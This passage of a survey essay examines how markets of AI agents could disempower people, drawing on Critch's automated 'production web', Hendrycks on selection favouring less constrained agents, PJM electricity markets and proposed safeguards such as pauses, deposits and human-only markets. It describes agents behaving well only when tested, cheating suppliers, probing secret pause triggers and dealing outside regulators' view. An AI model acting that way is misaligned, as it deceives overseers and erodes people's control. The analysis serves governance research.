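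People benefit for a long time. The web sells them goods so cheaply that courts, which look for harm to consumers, find none. The firms' boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air, which machines don't need in the way people do.

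An economy that delivers nothing to people can grow faster than one that does, as the two-industry economy of electricity and steel shows. Its industries make 20 units of each good, use up 10 as inputs, and send the other 10 to households. If they kept the households' share, they would have 20 units of each to use as inputs, enough to make 40 of each in the next round, then 80, and so on until they ran out of something else.

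Ordinary investors would not want this, because they invest to consume later. In Critch's story, the firms' aims have drifted. Their developers trained them to be productive in the early years of the boom, and nobody can now tell what goal that training gave them.

In different versions of Critch's story, software replaces managers before engineers or engineers before managers, and banks fall behind or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever removes the next delay. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. Similarly, if the region shut down or fixed one automated firm, another would take its customers. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as align each AI system.

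The story may depend on misaligned AI more than this suggests. An AI manager that really served its firm's owners would warn them that the water was running out, because they need it too. The story ends badly only if the systems fail to give that warning or people fail to act on it together. In Critch's version with automated banks, people fail to act together. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

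Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. The estimate is a personal judgement about a process nobody has observed.

### Selection among agents

Even if every developer began with good intentions, competition could change which agents survive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that natural selection doesn't require biology. It requires only that individuals differ, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. AI agents could easily meet all three conditions. Firms adapt agents to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy whatever works.

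Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents with weaker constraints. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will sometimes earn less. Selection can also favour agents that are hard to remove. If a firm can switch off one agent in a minute but relies on another to run its payroll, suppliers and building, the firm is more likely to keep the second when it makes cuts, even if neither agent has any desire to survive.

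A small calculation shows how fast selection might work. Two kinds of agent start out equal in number. Each agent earns a return of 10 per cent per period and uses it to pay for more agents like itself. "Keepers" reinvest everything, so their number grows by 10 per cent. "Sharers" spend 5 per cent of their returns on human interests, so their number grows by 9.5 per cent. After *n* periods, the sharers' fraction of the population is

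1.095^*n* / (1.095^*n* + 1.10^*n*).

This is 39 per cent after 100 periods and 1 per cent after 1,000. Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Sharers after 100 periods | Sharers after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 9.5% against 10% | 39% | 1% |
| Slower growth, 0.95% against 1% | 49% | 38% |
| Customers' trust raises sharers' returns from 10% to 10.6% | 52% | 65% |
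| A law makes every agent spend 5% | 50% | 50% |

The original result requires that spending on people brings the sharers no advantage, that nobody makes the keepers contribute, and that growth stays fast. Growth can't stay fast for 1,000 periods, because a population growing by 10 per cent per period would end up more than 10⁴¹ times as large. If a period is a year, the sharers would still make up over a third of all agents after a century, and both their number and their spending on people would have grown about 8,700-fold. People would have lost influence relative to the keepers but would receive far more than before. People would be in danger if the keepers used their growing majority to take land or energy from everyone else.

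The calculation also assumes that nobody chooses which agents to copy. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures and could work in software. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) dispute that it will work this way on AI. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, in which people selected for friendliness and obedience. On this view, agents are unlikely to become selfish even under fierce competition, because their buyers want helpful ones.

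Breeders can select only for traits they can see. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and polluted more on the road. An agent that behaves well only when tested would also pass a breeder's inspection. Breeders also select for what they themselves want, so domestication protects an agent's owner better than it protects anyone else. Some people bred dogs to fight. The best agents in the vending-machine simulations cheated suppliers, and a shop owner who looked only at the bank balance would keep copying such an agent.

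### Law, property and further attempts

Firms already face the kind of selection that worries Hendrycks. A factory that dumps its waste in a river has lower costs than one that treats its waste, and would outgrow the cleaner factory if nobody intervened. Governments intervene with taxes, fines and prison sentences, which they could also impose on the owners of AI agents. Suppose that the region requires every agent to spend 5 per cent of its returns on human interests, and inspectors catch one in twenty keepers each period. If they confiscate a tenth of what each of those keepers owned at the start of the period, the keepers as a group grow by 9.5 per cent, the same as the sharers. With a larger fine, the keepers would grow more slowly than the sharers.

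This works only if inspectors can recognise a keeper and the law covers the places where keepers operate. If a neighbouring region has no such rule, the arithmetic applies to the regions instead, and the regulated region's share of their joint economy falls from half to 39 per cent after 100 periods. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the motive to evade it. They expect limits on AI's role in the economy to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

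Property could protect people who no longer earn wages. A resident who owns shares in the automated steelworks is entitled to part of its profits even if it employs no one. But many people own very little, and ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats mostly kept their estates, though, so the example shows a loss of relative influence more than a fall into poverty.

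A world with many AIs also lets developers try again, whereas a single all-powerful AI would give them only one attempt. Millidge, who expects a world with many AIs, argues that the first powerful AI would not have to be perfect, because later ones would soon overtake it and developers could learn from its faults. Developers got language models to behave reasonably well by trial and error on earlier models, and Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen anything like it.

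Millidge also thinks many AIs could restrain a few dangerous ones, much as societies restrain criminals. This requires enough aligned AIs, and it fails if attacking is much easier than defending.

But Millidge takes seriously the worry that competition will undo these advantages. Like the sharers, AIs that devote some effort to people may expand more slowly than AIs that don't. AIs that keep learning from each other may also drift from their original values, and even random drift would probably be harmful because most possible values are not human ones. Millidge adds that precautions that stop a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals also stop an aligned AI from disabling misaligned ones.

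The value of later attempts depends on who controls the replacement of old systems. People can learn from each failure and apply the lesson if they can still withdraw a faulty agent and choose its successor. But once an agent handles payroll and dealings with suppliers, they may learn what is wrong and be unable to act on it.

### Agents that bargain for people

AI could also strengthen the people it threatens to sideline. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes giving everyone an agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. The idea draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining were easy. It rarely is, because those affected have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. *The Coasean Singularity?*,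 a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also expects agents to make these steps much easier.

In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street on a diesel lorry's planned route. The family's agent quotes a high price for the fumes, and the lorry's agent either pays it or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour in labour has to reach hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices at once. Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to demand payment from a polluting factory. Scattered residents rarely manage this today, so such agents would give them power they lack.

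Holdouts are a harder problem. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can demand a very high price. Krier suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into a single offer. He thinks homeowners would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and would not increase their own payment. But if all homeowners receive the same amount, some can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three homeowners would accept 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 euros. Each must then receive 30,000 for all three to consent. If the third claims to need 40,000 and the developer can afford it, all three receive 40,000. Krier also proposes a tax on the value that people claim, which would make such exaggeration expensive.

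People also need legal rights or money to bargain with. For example, running the data centre's diesel generators saves its owner 300 euros but does 500 euros of damage to the neighbours' health. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least 500 euros to run the generators, so they stay off. If the owner has a right to pollute, the neighbours could pay a little over 300 euros to keep them off. But if the neighbours can raise only 200 euros, the generators run, however skilful their agents are.

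Krier accepts that the initial distribution of rights matters for this reason, and leaves that distribution to democratic politics. He also proposes publicly funded agents for people who can't afford them, and equal votes instead of bids on some community questions. These measures would help, but they depend on the state remaining responsive, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Personal agents make it easier for residents to organise, but a resident whose work nobody needs still can't exert pressure by withholding it. Even so, the remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest include AI delegates that faithfully represent people.

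Under Krier's proposal, the state would still enforce contracts and forbid anything that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. Within the law, the companies that provide agents could set their own terms, and within those terms each agent would serve its user. Krier expects competition to drive disloyal agents out of the market. But that requires users to notice the disloyalty, and in Project Deal the people with weaker agents mostly did not notice that they were getting worse prices.

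### Who can stop or correct a market

A household that switched off its own agent would still face the prices and terms that half a million other agents had settled on, and would have to deal with them by hand. Opting out may have other disadvantages too. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models tended to prefer products and papers described by a language model to those described by people. Someone who writes her own job application might lose to a rival who had an agent write his.

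Baronchelli borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an "actor", a representative who makes an agreement within its authority, and an "author", the person whom the agreement binds. An agent's principal is the author of each of its bargains. But when thousands of agents bargain, they also settle on going rates and standard terms that no principal authorised. In an experiment that Baronchelli describes, language-model agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference by itself, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed it.

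Suppose the region's agents start asking for a large deposit from anyone who buys power in winter. Agents that asked for deposits lost less money on unpaid bills, and others copied them without anyone proposing the practice. A family that can't afford the deposit complains. Its agent's provider replies that the agent found the best terms available, the power company says its terms are standard, and the marketplace's owner says it only hosts the trading. All three may be telling the truth. Baronchelli therefore asks whether a person harmed by any such system can reach someone with the authority to fix the problem.

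Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to prevent disorder. Baronchelli expects AI agents to have several sovereigns, because a few platforms would each govern their own agents tightly and nobody could settle disputes between platforms. If a power company's agent works on one platform and a family's agent on another, the family's platform can't discipline the power company's agent. Baronchelli would prefer to give different powers to different institutions, as existing markets do.

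A government could give a regulator authority over all the platforms, but the regulator would also need a practical way to intervene. In the crash of May 2010, a five-second pause helped because one exchange ran the E-mini futures market and could stop all trading in it. No single exchange could stop agents that trade directly with each other, in several countries and at prices people can't interpret. A market separated from the rest of the economy would be easier to halt.

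The regulator would also need to notice the problem in time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. Even if the regulator noticed in time, people may depend too heavily on the market to let anyone stop it. In Critch's version with automated banks, governments conclude that they could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who rely on them. The region's regulator would face a milder form of this on a cold evening, when it could suspend the power market only if engineers were ready to ration electricity by hand and knew which homes and hospital wards to supply first.

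## Arrangements that combine planning and markets

Engineers who rationed the region's electricity by hand in an emergency would be doing part of what American grid operators do every day. In much of the United States, competing firms own the power stations, but a central program decides which stations run, and people can override the program.

### A market run by an optimiser

According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), regional grid operators manage electricity transmission for 190 million people and also run the wholesale markets. These markets are the auctions that Pirrong likened to Lange's scheme, and their local prices can change every five minutes. The R Street Institute, a think tank, says the operator's software accepts the cheapest offers that will meet demand within the physical limits of the power stations and lines. The largest operator, PJM, uses a program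 that sets output ten minutes ahead, based on forecast conditions (FERC 2020).

Suppose the imagined region has a northern and a southern half, joined by one line that can carry 120 megawatts. Users need 100 megawatts in the north and 200 in the south. A northern power station offers up to 400 megawatts at €40 per megawatt-hour, and a southern one offers up to 400 at €70. The northern station would supply everyone if the line had no limit, but it can send only 120 megawatts south, so the southern station has to produce the other 80.

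| | No limit on the line | Limit of 120 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Northern station's output | 300 MW | 220 MW |
| Southern station's output | 0 MW | 80 MW |
| Cost per hour | €12,000 | €14,400 |
| Price in the north | €40 | €40 |
| Price in the south | €40 | €70 |

Penn State's *Locational Marginal Pricing* defines the price at each place as the operator's cost of delivering one more unit there. An extra megawatt-hour in the north comes from the northern station and costs €40. The line to the south is full, so an extra megawatt-hour in the south has to be generated there and costs €70. On a larger network, an extra unit can come from two places. In the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Locational Marginal Pricing Example*, a town that draws equally on a $20 generator and a $30 generator has a price of $25.

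The €30 gap between north and south is the line's shadow price. If the line could carry one more megawatt, a megawatt from the northern station would replace one from the southern station, saving €30 an hour. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* explains that operators calculate this saving for each full line and build it into local prices. A data centre's owner can then see that it would pay less in the north, and an investor can see what a second line would be worth.

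Users in the example pay €18,000 an hour (€4,000 in the north and €14,000 in the south), but the power stations receive €14,400. The remaining €3,600 is the line's 120 megawatts times €30. Monitoring Analytics (2020), PJM's independent market monitor, calls this difference congestion. Congestion in PJM came to about $3.2 billion in 2025. Monitoring Analytics recommends giving customers the rights to all of it.

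Operators can also run a power station whose offer the software did not accept. FERC's *Operator‐Initiated Commitments in RTO and ISO Markets* stresses that such an override is not necessarily a mistake. The software can't represent every physical problem, and when it misses one, the operator pays the owner of a more expensive station to run. Benson's *Ferc Requires Greater Transparency Regarding RTO/ISO Uplift* explains that customers cover the cost through a charge called uplift. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts PJM's uplift at $765 million, about 1 per cent of its total billing. More than half of that came in January, and two units at the Chalk Point power station received over a fifth of the year's total.

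### Market power and emergencies

The optimiser can calculate correctly and still produce a bad price. When the line is full, only the southern station can supply the last 80 megawatts, so the software has to accept its owner's offer even if she raises it from €70 to €200 per megawatt-hour. Her revenue then rises from €5,600 to €16,000 an hour, and southern users' bills rise from €14,000 to €40,000 an hour.

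PJM's rules let it hold a seller with too much market power to an offer based on cost. Monitoring Analytics judged that the structure of local energy markets was not competitive in 2025, but that sellers' behaviour and the overall results were. It attributes competitive results to rules of this kind and says the relevant model of competition "is not laissez faire". It still classed $6.35 of the average price of $50.73 per megawatt-hour as related to market power.

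The market has done worse at getting new power stations built in time. PJM holds separate auctions in which power station owners promise to have capacity available in a future year. The average price rose from $46 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $333 for 2027/28, yet the capacity secured for 2027/28 was only 14.4 per cent above expected peak demand, well short of the required 20 per cent. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, said that the capacity auctions were not competitive, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. Total costs rose to $80.5 billion, an increase that E&E News' *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* links to existing and planned data centres. Bowring's company now wants large data centres to bring their own new generation, which is closer to central planning than to relying on prices.

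Emergencies are hard for any payment scheme because they are rare. In January 2026, PJM's prices reflected a shortage for 22 five-minute intervals, less than two hours in total (PJM, 2026). PJM pays some power stations that are already running in step with the grid to be ready to supply extra power at short notice. When it called on them for more than ten minutes in 2025, they delivered on average 78 per cent of what they had promised. In the last three months of 2022, they delivered only 50 per cent. An owner can collect these payments for weeks before anyone finds out whether her station will deliver. The Congressional Research Service notes that some areas with capacity markets still had blackouts when demand was unusually high.

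### Sandbox economies

Electricity markets developed these rules over decades, but AI agents could build a market much faster. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them and by how easily they and the human economy affect each other.

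| | Open to the human economy | Closed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A licensed marketplace where people approve large payments | A test market with imaginary goods |
| Spontaneous | People's agents simply join existing markets | Agents trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is awkward |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to form without a plan and to be open to the human economy, unless somebody acts to prevent it. A crash among agents could then spread directly to people's savings. A completely closed economy would be safe but useless, so they look for ways to control what crosses the boundary. One is to give agents their own currency, such as credits. If agents bid up the price of computing time tenfold in credits, households would still have their euros for heating. That protection weakens as credits become easier to exchange for euros, and no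 single company decides how easy that is. If one provider connects its agents to customers' bank accounts, its competitors will want to do the same.

A designed economy could also give everyone the same starting budget. Tomašev and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction in which people with equal purchasing power bid for resources. The result should pass his *envy test*, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

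Suppose Anna and Ben each have 100 credits to spend on a shared supply of 10 units of extra heating and 10 hours of computing. At a price of 10 credits per unit or hour, Anna's agent buys 8 units of heating and 2 hours of computing, and Ben's buys 2 units and 8 hours. Either could have afforded the other's bundle, so if their agents chose well, neither envies the other. A planner would have had to ask or guess what each of them wanted.

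But equal budgets don't make the agents equally capable. If Ben's weaker agent pays an eighth more than it needs to, roughly the disadvantage that Anthropic found in Project Deal, his 100 credits buy what Anna can get for 89. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that people without agents would need another way to take part. Equal budgets also ignore unequal needs, such as those of a household with a dialysis machine. And one person could register twenty false identities and collect 2,000 credits. To prevent that, the market could require proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or confirmation from people already verified.

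Tomašev and colleagues also suggest *mission economies*, in which agents earn credits for work towards a public goal such as cutting pollution. Someone must still choose that goal, which is the same problem a central planner faces. Tomašev and colleagues cite Kirchherr and colleagues, who argue that such missions oversimplify problems, favour top-down government and pick winners in advance.

### Safeguards for markets of agents

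*Distributional AGI Safety* addresses the worry that individually limited agents might together be able to do almost any intellectual work, and that a network might reach that point unnoticed. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They report no experiments on these measures and describe many as "yet to be fully developed in practice", although some have precedents elsewhere.

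| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Cost or weakness | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled gates to the outside world | Crashes or dangerous abilities spreading | Makes the market less useful, and agents may overwhelm human checkers | None reported |
| Charges for harm to others | Pollution, spam, wasted computing | Somebody has to estimate the harm | Carbon costs are 4 per cent of PJM's energy price |
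| A registered legal owner for every agent | Harm that nobody answers for | Whoever runs the register can exclude people | None reported |
| Tamper-proof records of decisions | Harm that nobody can trace | Exposes private business | None reported |
| Deposits that cheats forfeit | Fraud | Ties up money, and the judge may be wrong | In a simulation with GPT-4o, warrants cut fakes from 46 to 14 per run |
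| Safety tests before entry | Agents that are easy to trick or hard to stop | Safer agents cost more and run slower | No test of a whole market reported |
| Limits on a group's computing power | Agents growing too powerful to control | May also block useful growth | None reported |
| Compulsory insurance | Careless owners, victims without compensation | Insurers have little experience on which to base premiums | None reported |

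The cost of safety tests could defeat their purpose. If a tested agent charges €1.05 for a job and an untested one charges €1, buyers who can't tell which is safer will choose the untested one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, but they admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. Requiring every agent to pass the tests would avoid the problem, unless buyers can go to another market without that requirement.

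Setting charges for harm raises a similar measurement problem. In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, agents share a database, and an agent that fills it with repetitive text makes it slower and less reliable for the others. The operator could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 per cent the same as existing ones. But readings from a second weather station that confirm those from the first would also look repetitive, even though the grid's forecasters would find them useful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable.

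The four layers protect best if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently misses a tenth of dangerous actions, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through all four. But one in ten gets through if every layer relies on the same AI model to recognise danger and that model misses the same tenth each time. Such shared failures are a practical concern because the proposal would use AI judges extensively to decide whether an agent had done its job and whether it should lose its deposit. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

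One argument for markets is that they may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can watch transactions but can't easily inspect a system's reasoning. This is plausible as long as the transactions go through the market. Two agents that can exchange messages elsewhere could settle a deal before regulators see any of it.

### Pauses, caps and a market for people

An authority can limit a market without deciding who gets what. The simplest limit is a pause, such as the five-second halt that helped end the 2010 flash crash. Tomašev and colleagues would start with milder steps, such as slowing the fastest agents or making each trade more expensive, and stop all non-essential activity only if those failed. Trading would resume once overseers understood what had happened. A pause gives people time, but it prevents anyone who urgently needs to buy from doing so, and agents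 that expect a pause have a reason to sell before it starts.

Agents could also learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers a pause, so *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends keeping the triggers secret and changing them. Brunnermeier reaches a different conclusion for central banks. He expects AI agents to understand the authorities better than the authorities understand them, so he thinks only genuine randomness would still work. For example, if the secret limit is 1,000 trades a minute, agents can find it by gradually trading more until they trigger a pause. If a computer draws a new limit at random each morning, knowing yesterday's limit doesn't help them predict today's. Otherwise he prefers blunt, simple rules, and he argued at Jackson Hole that regulation must move "toward simplicity and robustness", as Saphir reported for Reuters.

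A cap on a total quantity is one such rule. By Weitzman's reasoning, it suits cases where a small excess does great harm. Suppose the region's main line can safely supply its data centres with 300 megawatts on a cold evening. The authority issues permits for that amount and lets the data centres trade them. The authority has to know what the line can carry, but it doesn't have to decide whether the drug company's simulations matter more than the film. It also has to stop any one company from buying up the permits to shut down its rivals.

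Regulators could also limit reliance on one model, for example by allowing no model to run more than a fifth of the household agents. Kohli's simulations suggest that this would contain a fault at one provider but would do little about news that misleads every model. The limit would also force some households to use a model they liked less. In slides, Brunnermeier proposes making it easier to switch suppliers. Rajan warned in his reply that measures against concentrated ownership could increase "logical concentration", in which many systems think alike. Easy switching might have that effect if everyone switched to the same model. To illustrate the value of variety, Rajan asked three models to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly. Their verses differed, but a difference in style doesn't show that the models would trade differently in a panic.

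Brunnermeier's most distinctive remedy is to keep part of the financial market for people only. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, a newsletter by the former investment banker Byron Gilliam, quotes his reasoning. This slower market might see little trading in normal times, but regulators would move essential trading into it during a crash that nobody understood. Brunnermeier accepts some loss of efficiency in normal times in order to stop a cascade, and thinks the human market has to operate all the time or people will forget how to trade. Gilliam compares it to the spare trading floor that his bank kept in South London, with computers a decade out of date, which he and his colleagues visited once a year to check that it still worked.

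Unlike a spare trading floor, which needs only working computers, a spare market needs people willing to buy during a crash. If few people normally trade there, it may have few buyers when everyone arrives at once to sell. In a model by Çelebi, Kakhbod and Reppen (2023) of competition between a fast and a slow trading venue, technology that makes the two more different can weaken competition and raise fees. Improving the slow venue increases trading and makes traders better off, while improving the fast one has no clear effect. Giving a spare human market good equipment might therefore help, as long as people still make the decisions.

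Brunnermeier calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion", and his slides link this to dependence on AI. A bank that can't operate without its agents can't switch them off in practice, which is another reason to keep a human alternative in use. Rajan thinks such policies need more experience and debate. He points out that regulators already handle opaque or badly motivated human traders by requiring collateral and limiting the size of their bets, and he asks whether AI might calmly buy when people panic.

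### Competition inside a planner

A planner can also borrow from markets. The region's planner could ask several forecasting systems to predict tomorrow's demand and give more weight to the ones that have been most accurate. The way it rewards them affects what they predict. Suppose three forecasters all think that demand is equally likely to be 900 or 1,100 megawatts. If each loses points equal to the square of its error, its best forecast is 1,000, which always loses 10,000 points. A forecast of 900 loses nothing half the time and 40,000 points the other half, an average of 20,000.

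If the planner instead keeps only the most accurate forecaster, forecasters have an incentive to misreport their estimates. If all three predict 1,000, they tie, and each has a one-in-three chance of being kept. A forecaster that predicts 1,100 while the other two predict 1,000 raises its chance to one in two. Competition for a single prize can thus give the planner worse forecasts than asking one system would, and three copies of one model would add little in any case.

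The planner could use internal prices too. If it owned both power stations, it could run the same calculation using their costs instead of offers, and get the same prices of €40 in the north and €70 in the south. It could then let the managers of its southern data centres decide what to postpone, instead of ranking every job itself. The southern station would have no reason to ask for €200 unless the planner rewarded the station for its own profit. *Economy of Minds* showed that payments can organise agents within one system in a similar way.

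Internal competition therefore helps with knowledge and computation and can avoid some market power, but it gives people outside the planner no more control. A forecaster can warn of a shortage but can't act on the warning if the planner rejects it, as Mao rejected Peng Dehuai's in 1959. A frustrated manager can't leave and open a rival data centre either. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a traffic model by Geffner and colleagues in which such outside competition matters. A planner that controlled most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that made taking part worthwhile for everyone and also withstood competition. The best result for society required decentralised competition.

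### Who writes the rules

Several bodies shape the rules of PJM's market. Committees of PJM's members, which include companies that buy and sell power, vote on proposals, as they did on changes to the five-minute dispatch that Yoder (2020) reported in *PJM Stakeholders OK 5-Minute Dispatch Proposal*. FERC has to approve the rules. The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, is independent of both PJM's management and the traders. PJM once dropped a planned vote on dispatch rules after the monitor and others objected, according to RTO Insider.

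This makes the rules hard to capture and slow to change. Monitoring Analytics can only recommend changes. Since 2018 it has asked PJM to stop paying uplift to power stations that don't follow instructions, but by April 2026 PJM had not adopted the recommendation. A market of AI agents could change completely in much less time.

Small technical rules can also have large effects. Operators' software can let a line exceed its limit if respecting the limit would cost too much. Brooks explains that the *penalty factor* is the most an operator will pay to rearrange output before allowing this. In the two-station example, respecting the limit costs €30 for the last megawatt, so with a penalty factor of €25 the software would overload the line. Penalty factors accounted for $5.65 of PJM's average price of $50.73 in 2025, almost as much as everything the monitor linked to market power. A final rule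 from FERC requires operators to disclose these factors and how they can change them, and to publish each month the reason for every override.

The other mixtures also have rules that somebody could use to take control:

| Arrangement | Who would write the rules | Rule that could give them control |
|---|---|---|
| Designed sandbox | Whoever builds it | How many credits people get, and whether they can exchange them for money |
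| Spontaneous market of agents | Owners of the main marketplaces | Which agents may trade, and what buyers see first |
| Safeguards for agents | Registrars, certifiers and suppliers of AI judges | Who keeps a licence or deposit |
| Pauses and caps | A regulator | Which activity counts as essential, and who gets the first permits |
| Human-only market | A financial regulator | When trading has to move there |
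| Competition inside a planner | The planner's operators | What the agents earn rewards for |

*Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that its safeguards need some central machinery, and that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Suppose the region's regulator requires a safety certificate for every agent that trades electricity, and gradually refuses certificates to all but one company's agents. Half a million agents would still bid and prices would still move every five minutes, but that company could control how all the agents behaved. A court could intervene more easily if the law had required the regulator to publish its reasons for each refusal and had given a second body the power to issue certificates.
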